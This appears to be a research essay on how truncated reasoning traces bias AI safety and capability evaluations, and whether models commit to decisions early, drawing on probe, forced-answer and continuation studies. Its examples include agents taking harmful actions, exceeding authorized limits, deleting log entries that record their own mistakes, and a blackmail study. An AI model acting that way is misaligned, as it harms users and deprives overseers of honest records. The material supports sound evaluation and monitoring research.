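A token limit stops long traces, and the length of a trace depends on what the model is doing. Harder tasks take more steps. A model that is pulled two ways, for example by an instruction to finish a job and a rule that forbids the only way to do it, may write out both sides and reconsider several times. If such runs are also the ones most likely to end in harm, dropping them lowers the harm rate. The error is

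P(cut off) × [P(harm | finished) − P(harm | cut off)],

which for model A is 0.20 × (0.05 − 0.30) = −5 percentage points. The error could also go the other way, if a model does harm quickly and deliberates mainly when it is going to behave well.

Truncation can be uneven in studies that measure accuracy. In the study by Li and colleagues, 149 of the 185 cut-off answers came from the largest problems and only one from the smallest. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which 49.6% of answers hit the limit. The rate was 50% to 53% when the model had extra context and 38.6% when it did not. The researchers discarded the whole pilot, in which one condition had a reported accuracy of 63.6% but an accuracy of 82.9% on the complete answers.

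Cut-offs do not always become steadily more common as problems get harder. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 added binary numbers and ran out of tokens most often on problems of intermediate size. Leaving out the cut-off responses would have raised its accuracy at some sizes by up to 0.58 out of 1. All of these results concern correct answers. Harmful runs are plausibly over-represented among long runs too, but an evaluator has to check this for each test.

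*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) audits truncation with a similar product, multiplying the share of cut-off responses by the difference in pass rate between cut-off and complete ones. This is a quick way to find problems. In the one case above the paper's threshold, Qwen3-30B-A3B had fallen into loops of accent marks, which a higher length limit would not have fixed. But the pass rate for cut-off responses comes from a judge that scored the fragments, so a small product does not show that the finished responses would have scored the same.

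Missing outcomes can also go unnoticed. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, a language model acting as judge hit its own token limit in 63.3% of 2,000 responses. The software still extracted verdicts from those responses, although the judge may not have reached a conclusion. Evaluators therefore need to check how often the judge was cut off, as well as how often the model was.

### When reweighting works

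Suppose that half of model A's 200 runs were on easy tasks and half on hard ones. It finished all 100 easy runs, with 2 ending in harm. It finished only 60 of the hard runs, with 6 ending in harm, and all 40 cut-off runs were on hard tasks. Dropping them makes hard tasks count for too little. To correct this, the evaluator can let each finished hard run stand for 100 ÷ 60 = 1.67 runs, which gives

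(2 + 6 × 1.67) ÷ 200 = 6%.

Imputation, which fills in missing values with predictions, gives the same answer here. The finished hard runs ended in harm 10% of the time, so the evaluator would apply that rate to the 40 missing runs and expect 4 to be harmful, for a total of 12. In *multiple* imputation, the evaluator fills in the missing values at random several times, so that the final margin of error reflects the uncertainty about them. Carpenter and Smuk point out that when only the outcome is missing, imputing it from variables already in the analysis adds no information about how those variables relate to the outcome.

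Both methods are correct if the outcomes are missing at random once the evaluator knows the difficulty. The outcomes in the example don't meet this condition. Resampling the cut-off runs gave a 30% probability of harm, three times the rate among finished runs of the same difficulty. Reweighting raised the estimate from 5% to 6%, but the right answer was 10%.

More detailed adjustment may help, but the choice of variable matters. Earlier studies of coding agents often found that longer runs fail more. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that Mehtiyev and Assunção found, in 9,374 runs, that this relationship reversed once they controlled for task difficulty. An evaluator who adjusted for length and ignored difficulty could therefore correct in the wrong direction.

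Length is harder to correct for. With a single token limit, every cut-off trace is at least as long as the longest finished one, so there are no finished runs of similar length to give extra weight to. Reweighting has to assume that length makes no difference to the outcome once the task is known. If every run of some task hits the limit, there are no finished runs of that task to reweight either, and the evaluator can get the missing outcomes only by continuing those runs or running the task again with a higher limit.

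A text monitor's scores may help with the adjustment if the evaluator knows its error rates. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of runs that will end in harm and 10% of those that won't. If 12 of the 40 cut-off runs would have ended in harm, it would flag about 12.4 of them, and simply entering its flags as outcomes would work well. If only 2 would have, it would flag about 5.4, nearly three times the true number. The evaluator can undo this with

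*q* = (share flagged − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10),

but only if the error rates hold for cut-off traces. Rates measured on finished traces may not, because a fragment can end before the revealing sentence.

### Runs that can end in more than one way

Medical researchers call a patient *censored* if the patient leaves a study before the event being studied occurs. They may know that the patient was alive on day 20, but not what happened afterwards. To use this partial information in a Kaplan–Meier curve, they estimate the chance of surviving each interval from the patients still under observation, then multiply these chances together. This relies on censored patients having the same future risk as those who remain.

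This works well when there is only one event to wait for. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves to study when agents first claim a reward, and censors runs at step 20 if the agent has not claimed it. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) counts how many responses a model gives to a prompt before an unsafe one appears, and treats the count as censored if the evaluator stops sampling first.

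In a safety test, however, a run can finish harmfully or finish safely, and finishing safely makes later harm in that run impossible. Statisticians call these competing events. Suppose an agent starts 100 runs:

| Step | Runs still going | End in harm | Finish safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 18 |

All 100 runs end, 16 in harm. An evaluator who treats the safe finishes as censored finds a 10% risk at each step and calculates a total risk over three steps of 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. This assumes that the runs that finished safely would otherwise have kept facing the same risk.

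*Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* (Piovani, Nikolopoulos and Bonovas, 2021) describes this error in prominent studies of COVID-19. Researchers had censored patients when they left hospital alive, which exaggerated the risk of ventilation or death. Piovani and colleagues recommend counting discharged patients as free of the event until day 28, the end of the study, because they were very unlikely to relapse before then. Keeping safely finished runs in the count applies the same correction to the agent and gives the correct 16%.

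The general solution is the cumulative incidence, which Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, applies to agents that may complete a task, stop safely or act outside their authorized limits:

F(*K*) = Σ *e*ₜ × (1 − *h*₁) × … × (1 − *h*ₜ₋₁), summed over steps *t* = 1 to *K*.

Here *e*ₜ is the chance that a run still going at step *t* ends in harm at that step, and *h*ₜ is the chance that it ends there in any way. In the example, F(3) = 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 16%.

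Bouke treats runs that exhaust their budget as censored. This is valid if the evaluator fixed the number of steps in advance, and it gives the rate of harm *within* those steps, which for model A would be 4%. The curve stops at the limit because no run was observed past it. A token limit is harder to handle if the evaluator counts time in actions, since an agent that reasons at length reaches the limit after fewer actions, and its future risk may differ from that of an agent that reasons briefly. Stopping runs when they start to look dangerous also breaks the assumption that stopping is unrelated to future risk.

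One remedy is to assign token limits to runs at random, such as 8,000 for some and 32,000 for others. The longer runs show what happens after 8,000 tokens, provided the model doesn't know its limit and adjust to it. Few published evaluations would support any such analysis. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failure, and 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget.

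### The direction of the bias

Many tests measure how often an event happens, and they usually count a run that stops early as one in which it did not. If the event would have happened later in any of those runs, the reported rate is too low. This makes the model look better when the event is a failure and worse when it is a success.

| Type of test | Event counted | Effect of counting cut-off runs as "no event" | Scoring rule with the opposite bias |
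|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | The model complies | Attack success rate too low, so the model looks safer | Treat anything except an explicit refusal as compliance |
| Over-refusal of harmless requests | The model refuses | Refusal rate too low, so the model looks more helpful | Treat any response without a useful answer as a refusal |
| Dangerous capability | The model completes a harmful task | Success rate too low, so the model looks less capable | Treat partial progress as success |
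| Misaligned action | The agent takes a harmful action | Harm rate too low, so the agent looks better behaved | Treat an unfinished plan as an action |

Refusal and over-refusal tests are meant to check each other, since a model that refuses everything does well on the first and badly on the second. This check fails when runs are truncated. A model that hit the token limit on every prompt would answer none of them but still get a perfect score on both tests, because its attack success rate and over-refusal rate would both be zero.

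A version of this problem is familiar from capability tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training reasoning models, warns that an attempt scores zero if the token limit stops it before the answer, so the reported accuracy depends on that limit. It advises checking how often this happens, then raising the limit and measuring again. A low score on an ordinary benchmark loses the developer some prestige, but on a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, it could lead the developer to release a model that is more dangerous than the result suggests. Dropping the cut-off runs may instead make the score too high, because the remaining tasks are probably easier.

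The direction also changes when the harm is a failure to act. If a test measures whether an agent will report a safety fault, a run that stops before the agent does so will count against it, even if the agent was about to write the report.

### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

The statistician William Cochran and colleagues proposed worst-case calculations for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Evaluators can make the same complaint. A developer deciding whether to release model A learns little from a range of 4% to 24%, and if half the runs hit the limit, the range is 50 percentage points wide.

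Manski replies that the evidence supports only a wide range, and that a narrower one rests on assumptions people may have no reason to accept. He also argues that a decision does not always require a single estimate. Suppose the developer must choose between models A and B. The maximin rule is to pick the option with the better worst case, which is B, at 5% against 24% for A. Another rule is to minimize the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between the chosen option and the best one. Choosing A could lead to as much as 19 percentage points more harm than B, while choosing B could lead to at most one point more than A. B is the better choice under both rules, although the bounds do not show which model is safer.

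Bounds can also show which of two methods did better despite missing data. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tested ways of getting language models to predict people's survey answers, and bounded the results by treating each missing prediction as the best or worst possible. In 256 of 270 comparisons, the worst case did not change which method did better in the sample. The result was clear in only 102 comparisons after also allowing for chance in who took part, so random variation was a larger obstacle than missing predictions in this study.

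The objection is stronger when the developer has a fixed threshold. If it releases only models with a harm rate below 10%, a range of 4% to 24% doesn't settle whether to release the model. A developer using maximin would reject model A, but would also reject any other model with enough cut-off runs, including one that was merely verbose.

If the evaluator assumes only that cut-off runs are no safer on average than finished ones, the lower bound on model A's harm rate rises from 4% to 5%, and A can at best tie with B. Jackson and colleagues suggest a more gradual approach, in which the analyst assumes that the odds of the bad outcome among people with missing outcomes are some multiple of the odds among those who reported back. For model A, the overall harm rate is 5.9% if the odds of harm are twice as high in cut-off runs as in finished ones, 8.2% if they are five times as high, and 10% if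 they are about eight times as high. The developer can then discuss whether a factor of eight is believable. In one smoking trial with 24% of outcomes missing, the estimated odds ratio for the treatment ranged from 0.40 to 1.05 under extreme assumptions, but only from 0.59 to 0.79 under moderate ones.

Evaluators of AI models can also go back and collect the missing outcomes, which survey statisticians usually cannot do. If the evaluator can continue 30 of the 40 unfinished runs, and their average probability of harm is 0.30, that adds 9 expected harmful runs. Counting the other 10 as all harmless or all harmful gives bounds of 17 ÷ 200 = 8.5% and 27 ÷ 200 = 13.5%, before allowing for sampling error. The range shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5, with no assumption about the runs that the evaluator could not continue.

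## Whether the decision is already made when the reasoning is cut

An unfinished trace is easier to judge if the model had settled on its action before the cut, because nearly every continuation would then end the same way and an evaluator could learn the outcome from a few of them. A trace's *commitment point* is the point after which nearly all continuations end in the same outcome. Reasoning after that point is *performative* if it still reads like deliberation. Researchers have looked for early commitment mostly when models answer exam questions or decide whether to refuse a request, and have found it in some of these decisions but not in others.

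### Cutting after every sentence

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a few sentences of reasoning before answering each multiple-choice question. The researchers cut the reasoning after every sentence, asked the model for an answer at each cut, and compared it with the answer after the full reasoning. If the answers already match at an early cut, the model had probably reached its conclusion before writing the remaining sentences.

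The *area over the curve* reduces this to one number. The curve shows the share of matching answers against the share of the reasoning the model was allowed to use, and the area is measured between the curve and 100%. It is roughly the average rate at which a partial trace gave a different answer from the full one. The area is zero if the answers match at every cut, and 0.25 if half match with no reasoning and the match rate then rises in a straight line to 100%.

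| Question set | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
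| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time without reasoning, so its answers were mostly settled before it reasoned. On AQuA, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the rate at which answers from cut reasoning matched the final answer stayed low until the last two sentences. Accuracy gains are a poor measure of how much the reasoning mattered. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so most of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

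The traces in Lanham and colleagues' test averaged four sentences, and the model predates the training methods that produce traces of thousands of tokens. The test also forced the model to answer instead of letting it finish naturally. The results therefore can't show where the commitment point lies in a long modern trace, but later studies have also found that the point depends heavily on the question.

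### Refusals

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* is the most detailed study of early commitment in a safety decision. It tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful requests and several thousand harmless ones that look suspicious. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final response was a refusal.

The researchers first trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning. The probe predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. A classifier that saw only the first token's text performed close to chance. The activations at that position already reflect the whole prompt, and the refusal signal rose sharply near the end of the prompt.

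This probe does predict natural finishes. The researchers let each trace run for up to 16,384 tokens and had to close fewer than 1% of the original models' traces. But they collected only one response per prompt for this test, so the probe may have learned which prompts a model tends to refuse. It may even be unable to tell apart runs of the same prompt. Van Deventer and colleagues found that two larger models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families nearly always begin with "Okay". If every run of a prompt starts with the same token, the activations at that token are also the same, so the probe has to give every run the same score. That score would only estimate how often the model refuses the prompt.

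The researchers also measured the distance between the average activations of refusing and complying runs along the trace, relative to the variation within each group. This distance was large at the first token, shrank in the middle and grew again at the end. An evaluator whose trace is cut off halfway may therefore learn more from the activations at the start of the trace than from those at the cut.

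A second experiment looked at responses from partial traces. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from every cut. If *q* is the share of those responses that are refusals, then

continuation variance = 4*q*(1 − *q*), averaged over the traces.

Disagreement between responses is measured as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share that give the same answer. This is 0 if all the responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. In all four models it was below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace, and it fell further as the prefix grew. A *q* of 0.95 gives 0.19, so a value just under 0.2 fits a model that gives the same answer in about 95% of its responses.

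It also fits a less reassuring mixture, in which four fifths of the prefixes are completely settled and one fifth are coin flips. With only eight responses per cut, a true coin flip averages 0.875 instead of 1, so the average across all prefixes would be about 0.18. An evaluator would be wrong to treat one of the coin-flip prefixes as decided.

The meaning of the low variance depends on whether the researchers ended the reasoning at the cut or let the model continue it. The main text describes sampling final responses "conditioned on each prefix", which could mean either. According to the appendix, in a related experiment with the same kind of budget, the model "is forced to produce a final answer" after the cut. The paper also treats a budget of 0% as no reasoning, which makes sense only if the budget ends the reasoning. So the continuation variance almost certainly describes answers the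 model was forced to give at the cut.

That weakens the paper's claim that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace. A model might refuse in 2% of its responses if stopped at the 20% mark, but in 98% after finishing its reasoning. The continuation variance would be 0.08 at both points, even though the decision had reversed. Low variance at a cut shows that the model responds consistently if stopped there. It would have shown that the final outcome was settled if the researchers had let the reasoning continue from the cut.

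Other results in the paper suggest that reversals are uncommon but do occur. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without it. Reasoning changed the majority response on 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of request. In most models, compliance tended to rise as the researchers allowed more of the trace. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little.

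### Changes of mind on the page

To test whether a decision is still open when a trace contains reasoning for both refusing and complying, the Princeton researchers had three language models label every sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance at least once. For each switch, they again cut the trace, once just before the switch and once just after it, and sampled 100 final responses from each point.

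In 71% to 92% of the switches, the refusal rate did not change by a statistically significant amount. About three quarters of all switches came when at least 95% of the responses already agreed. When the rate did change significantly, it nearly always moved in the direction the text suggested, but such switches were rare, at roughly 9 to 19 per 100 traces. However, with 100 responses on each side of a switch, a change when the refusal rate is near 50% has to reach about 14 percentage points to be significant, so some of the switches that the paper calls performative may have had a moderate effect.

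A remark that a request might be dangerous usually has little effect on the chance of refusal, just as the sentences about self-preservation had little effect in the blackmail study.

Some models seem to reverse direction late in their reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* describes work by Yin and colleagues (2025) on poorly aligned reasoning models, which recognized harmful requests and leaned strongly towards refusal through most of their reasoning. This leaning then dropped sharply in the last tokens before the response, so a forecast from an earlier cut would have wrongly predicted refusal. Chan and colleagues estimate that reliable prediction takes about half the trace, which also suggests that commitment after 20% is not a general rule.

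Training can change how early a model's decision can be detected. When the Princeton researchers fine-tuned models on safety reasoning written by other models, the first-token probe's AUROC fell by 0.11 on average. Fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning left the early signal intact. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a commitment point measured on one version of a model still holds after further safety training.

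### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of finding a model's answer before it finishes reasoning: a probe, a forced answer and a text monitor. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B on four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science.

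The researchers trained probes to predict the model's final answer. Probes that read a single token were right at most 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token in the prefix and combine the activations accordingly, did better. Goodfire, where most of the team works, reports in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the best attention probe averaged 88% on MMLU across all positions in the trace.

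On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, while the monitor did so only later. For a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together, which suggests that the model was still working out the answer.

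The team measured this difference with a performativity rate, the gap between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace. It is large when the probe is accurate from the start and the monitor becomes accurate only later, and close to zero when both improve together. The team also tried stopping each trace once the probe's confidence reached a threshold (95% for DeepSeek-R1) and using the probe's prediction as the answer.

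| Model and questions | Performativity rate | Tokens saved by stopping early | Accuracy relative to full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

Difficulty is only part of the explanation, since GPT-OSS still had a sizable gap on the hard questions. Capability also matters: for smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe needed more of the trace to predict the answer to an MMLU question, and for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy started near chance. A larger model may simply recall an answer that a smaller one has to work out. If this pattern continues, newer models will more often have an answer before they start writing.

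The comparison is somewhat unfair to the text monitor. Boppana and colleagues told it to reply "N/A" unless the trace gave enough evidence of an answer, because they did not want it to solve the question itself. Its score therefore measures when the text reveals an answer, not how well a reader could guess one. On an easy recall question, a capable monitor that was allowed to guess would often have matched DeepSeek-R1's answer from the first token.

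Words that signal a change of course are some evidence that the outcome is still open. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. However, the researchers found no consistent link between when the model wrote such phrases and when the probe's prediction shifted. A trace that ends in "Wait" is more likely than average to be undecided, but the "Wait" may come before a shift, after it or without one.

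A broader study, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, covered nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, the researchers estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's activations, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They also checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of about 168,000 mismatches, 58.0% were steps where the probability barely moved while the model went on writing. Replacing the text of such steps with other material left accuracy essentially unchanged.

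Agreement ranged from 92% of steps for one model on a set of academic knowledge questions to 4% for another on planning problems, and it varied much more between problem sets than between model families. But a probability of 0.3 is weak evidence of commitment, because the other answers could still share the remaining 70%. The measure also tracks the *correct* answer, which may not be the one the model ends up giving. The study supports the view that models write a lot of text that no longer affects their answers, but it does not locate the point after which nearly all continuations agree.

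### Stopping early to save tokens

Companies that serve reasoning models pay for every token, so they want to stop a trace once its answer is final. With a reliable way to do this, an evaluator could also determine whether a trace was cut after the commitment point. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) reviews the main approaches. DEER prompts the model for trial answers and stops when the model's confidence in one is high. Other methods stop when several trial answers in a row agree, or train a classifier to detect when the answer has settled. According to a study the paper cites, the trial answer on mathematics benchmarks typically stops changing after about 60% of the reasoning steps.

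*LYNX* (2025) runs a probe whenever a cue word appears in the trace and uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to set the confidence threshold for stopping. Several other methods also have statistical guarantees, but those guarantees cover different things.

*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what an evaluator needs. One of its probes predicts whether the model's answer at the current point matches its answer at the full budget, regardless of correctness. The paper's methods cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% on problems similar to the training data and by up to 20% on others, while preserving performance.

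*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) limits errors, measured against the true answer. Its method also stops the reasoning when the model's confidence rises too slowly, because the model will probably not solve the problem in time. A trace that ends for this reason has not reached a commitment point, so an evaluator cannot assume that every early stop marks a settled answer.

Dong and colleagues limit the share of questions that the model gets wrong when stopped early but would have answered correctly after full reasoning. They call these questions lost. They choose a stopping rule with Learn-then-Test, a procedure that *Thought calibration* also uses. The procedure tries each candidate rule on held-out questions and accepts it only if a rule that broke the limit would be unlikely to lose so few. Suppose the limit is 5% and there are 99 held-out questions. A rule that really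 loses 5% of questions would lose at most one of the 99 about 4% of the time, and at most two about 12% of the time. At 95% confidence, the procedure therefore accepts a rule that loses one question and rejects a rule that loses two.

The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the held-out ones. When Dong and colleagues set a rule on one benchmark and used it on another, it exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new benchmark fixed this. An evaluator could likewise calibrate on finished runs of the same safety test, but would have to assume that unfinished runs behave similarly.

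A method can save tokens without finding the commitment point. Under the same 5% limit, Dong and colleagues' learned rule saved 22.7% of tokens on average across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while cutting every trace at one fixed length, chosen separately for each combination, saved 20.5%. The fixed cut does not depend on what the model is writing, and some of its savings come from shortening traces that would have ended in a wrong answer anyway.

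### The same accuracy with different answers

Early-exit studies often report that accuracy barely changes. This can be true even if many individual answers change, because some go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. Dong and colleagues write the difference as

accuracy with full reasoning − accuracy when stopped early = share lost − share gained.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right after full reasoning. When stopped early, it gets 50 of those wrong but 50 others right. Accuracy is 80% both times, but at least 100 answers are different. The number may be higher, because a wrong answer can also change into another wrong answer. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy when stopped early was 100.8% of the original, so some of its answers must have changed from wrong to right.

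In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut short the reasoning traces of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 500 mathematics problems and prompted it to answer at once. Of the answers that were correct with full reasoning, over 90% stayed correct when the model kept three quarters of its reasoning, about 75% when it kept half, and nearly 50% when it kept a quarter. Some originally wrong answers became right, and this happened more often with earlier cuts. Han and colleagues conclude that the model gathers most of the crucial information early. On these figures, though, if a trace is cut halfway and the full reasoning would have led to a correct answer, the forced answer is wrong about one time in four.

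One trace can also pass through several answers. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for the age of a man named Allen in ten years' time, which is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and the researchers asked for trial answers along the way:

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

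The model already had its answer halfway through its reasoning and used the second half to confirm it. But a rule that ended the reasoning as soon as two answers agreed would have ended it at 128 tokens, with the wrong answer.

Averages also hide how late models settle on some answers. Among the GPQA-Diamond questions that two Qwen3 models eventually answered correctly, the models settled on the correct answer for one in ten only after roughly 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. On MMLU-Pro, another set of multiple-choice questions, the same models settled for one in ten only after about 2,000 to 3,100 tokens. A token limit stops the longest traces, so the unfinished runs that an evaluator has to judge may include an unusually large share of late decisions.

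An evaluator who needs only the overall harm rate can tolerate changes of decision after the cut if they cancel out, but in a safety test they may not. Early answers will make a model look more dangerous than it is if it often decides against harmful actions late in its reasoning, and safer than it is if it often decides on them late.

### Decisions that form during the reasoning

Even on MMLU, some answers change late. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first applied the rules of Python 2, and after it had considered each option, the probe gave answer B a probability of 90%. At step 38, the model brought up the difference between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction shifted as well. If the trace had broken off at step 37, the probe would have given a high probability to the wrong answer. The example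 shows that high confidence at the cut can come before the commitment point. It does not show that the probe was faulty, because a well-calibrated probe should be wrong about one time in ten at that confidence level.

The clearest evidence of a late decision comes from a choice between acting and doing nothing. In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision about as well as a text classifier did. The decision became highly predictable only at the end.

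The researchers also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe at the same position in that version had an AUROC of 0.997, so a probe can read a decision there if the model has already made one. In the original model, the early activations did contain information about the kind of help the conversation needed, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. This information weakened as the decision became clearer. Early activations can therefore show what a case is about even when they don't show what the model will do.

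Qwen3-8B was also one of the four models in the refusal study, where a probe on the first token of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.97 across harmful and harmless requests combined. The same model's decision can therefore look almost fully made before it reasons about one kind of choice and hardly made at all before it reasons about another. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because the refusal prompts ranged from harmless questions to attempts to get dangerous instructions, while *Why2Speak* compared cases within the same family, which are harder to tell apart from the prompt alone.

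A decision can also form without a single turning point. In experiments by Macar and colleagues, for example, the influence of a hint built up gradually.

### Where early commitment has support

There is good evidence that models commit early on easy multiple-choice recall questions, where probes trained on the model's eventual answers predict them from the start. The evidence is fairly good for refusals of single requests, but the first-token probe may mostly recognize the prompt, and the results from partial traces probably come from forced answers. On difficult science and mathematics questions, the answer often forms as the model writes. In the one careful test of whether a model would act or stay silent, the decision appeared only at the end.

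Researchers have hardly tested early commitment in agents that make many choices in a row. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* covers neither deception nor conversations with several turns, and its largest main model has 20 billion parameters. The experiments with exam questions end in a single answer. In the navigation study with GPT-OSS-20B, a probe's accuracy fell quickly as it had to predict more moves ahead.

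Agents can also be expected to be less committed at the cut, because they usually reason again after each tool result, and the later results do not exist yet. Suppose an agent has settled on opening a log file when its trace breaks off. It has not yet read the entry that records its own mistake, so it cannot have decided whether to delete that entry. All 100 continuations may open the file and 30 of them then delete the entry, in which case the probability of harm at the cut was 0.3 even though the next action was certain.

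## Whether a forced early answer matches what the model would have done

Much of the evidence for early commitment comes from forced answers, including the tests by Lanham and colleagues and by Boppana and colleagues. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the method as "explicitly intervening to halt further reasoning". A forced answer shows what the model does when it is stopped at the cut, but an evaluator with an unfinished run usually wants to know what the model would have done if it had kept going.

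*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* gives an exact relation between the two. Let *F* be the probability of an outcome if the model has to answer now, and *N* the probability of the same outcome if it finishes naturally. At the end of the trace the two are equal, because no reasoning is left. It follows that

*N* − *F* = the expected change in *F* over the rest of the trace.

In the example of the agent and its log, *F* is 0.55 and *N* is 0.30, so the remaining reasoning would lower the forced rate by 25 percentage points on average. *F* can drift in a predictable direction as the model reasons, but *N* cannot, because a correct forecast already accounts for everything the model might write next.

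A model's accuracy when forced to answer early can differ from its accuracy when it finishes reasoning, so one cannot be used in place of the other. In the paper's example, two traces each have a 50% chance of ending in a correct answer, but if the model has to answer immediately, it is right 75% of the time in one trace and 25% in the other.

### Both outcomes from the same prefix

In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) measured both quantities on questions with known answers. They cut finished traces at nine points, from 10% to 90% of their length. To force an answer, they added "Therefore, the final answer is" and the start of an answer box, then gave the model at most 64 tokens. To estimate the natural finish, they ran eight continuations from the same cut. The table shows the share of correct answers at the 10% cut.

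| Model | Mathematics, forced | Mathematics, continued | Graduate science, forced | Graduate science, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25% | 70% | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 75% | 34% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22% | 92% | 19% | 82% |

In one problem, Qwen3-32B had to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. The forced answer was 50, while all eight continuations reached the correct answer, −50. The gap between forced answers and continuations shrank as the prefix grew, to less than five points at 70% of the trace.

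Wang and Zhu conclude that the model has the answer before it can output it. A simpler explanation is that the model solved the problem during the rest of the reasoning in the continuations. Qwen3-32B solves 82% of the mathematics problems from scratch, so its continuations could succeed 75% of the time after a tenth of the trace even if it didn't yet have the answer. Under either explanation, an answer forced early in the trace was a poor predictor of what the model would have answered.

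An evaluator also can't apply the 70% figure to a real unfinished run. Wang and Zhu knew how long each trace was because they had let it finish. A fragment of 5,000 tokens might be 90% of a short trace or 10% of a long one.

The gap is much smaller when the forced answer is already right. *Conserved Verdicts* took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave a correct forced answer to a mathematics problem, and ran four continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points. Most of the losses came from a few problems. But a safety evaluator has no answer key, so they can't use correctness to tell which forced answers are likely to last.

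Wrong answers can also persist. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026), a Qwen model continued from prefixes that had produced a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It gave the right answer 20% to 30% of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 27% to 38% of the time when it could reason at length. Between 36% and 56% of the continuations ended in the same wrong answer. The difference between forced and natural outcomes was far smaller than in Wang and Zhu's tests, which used other questions and did not select prefixes by whether the early answer was wrong.

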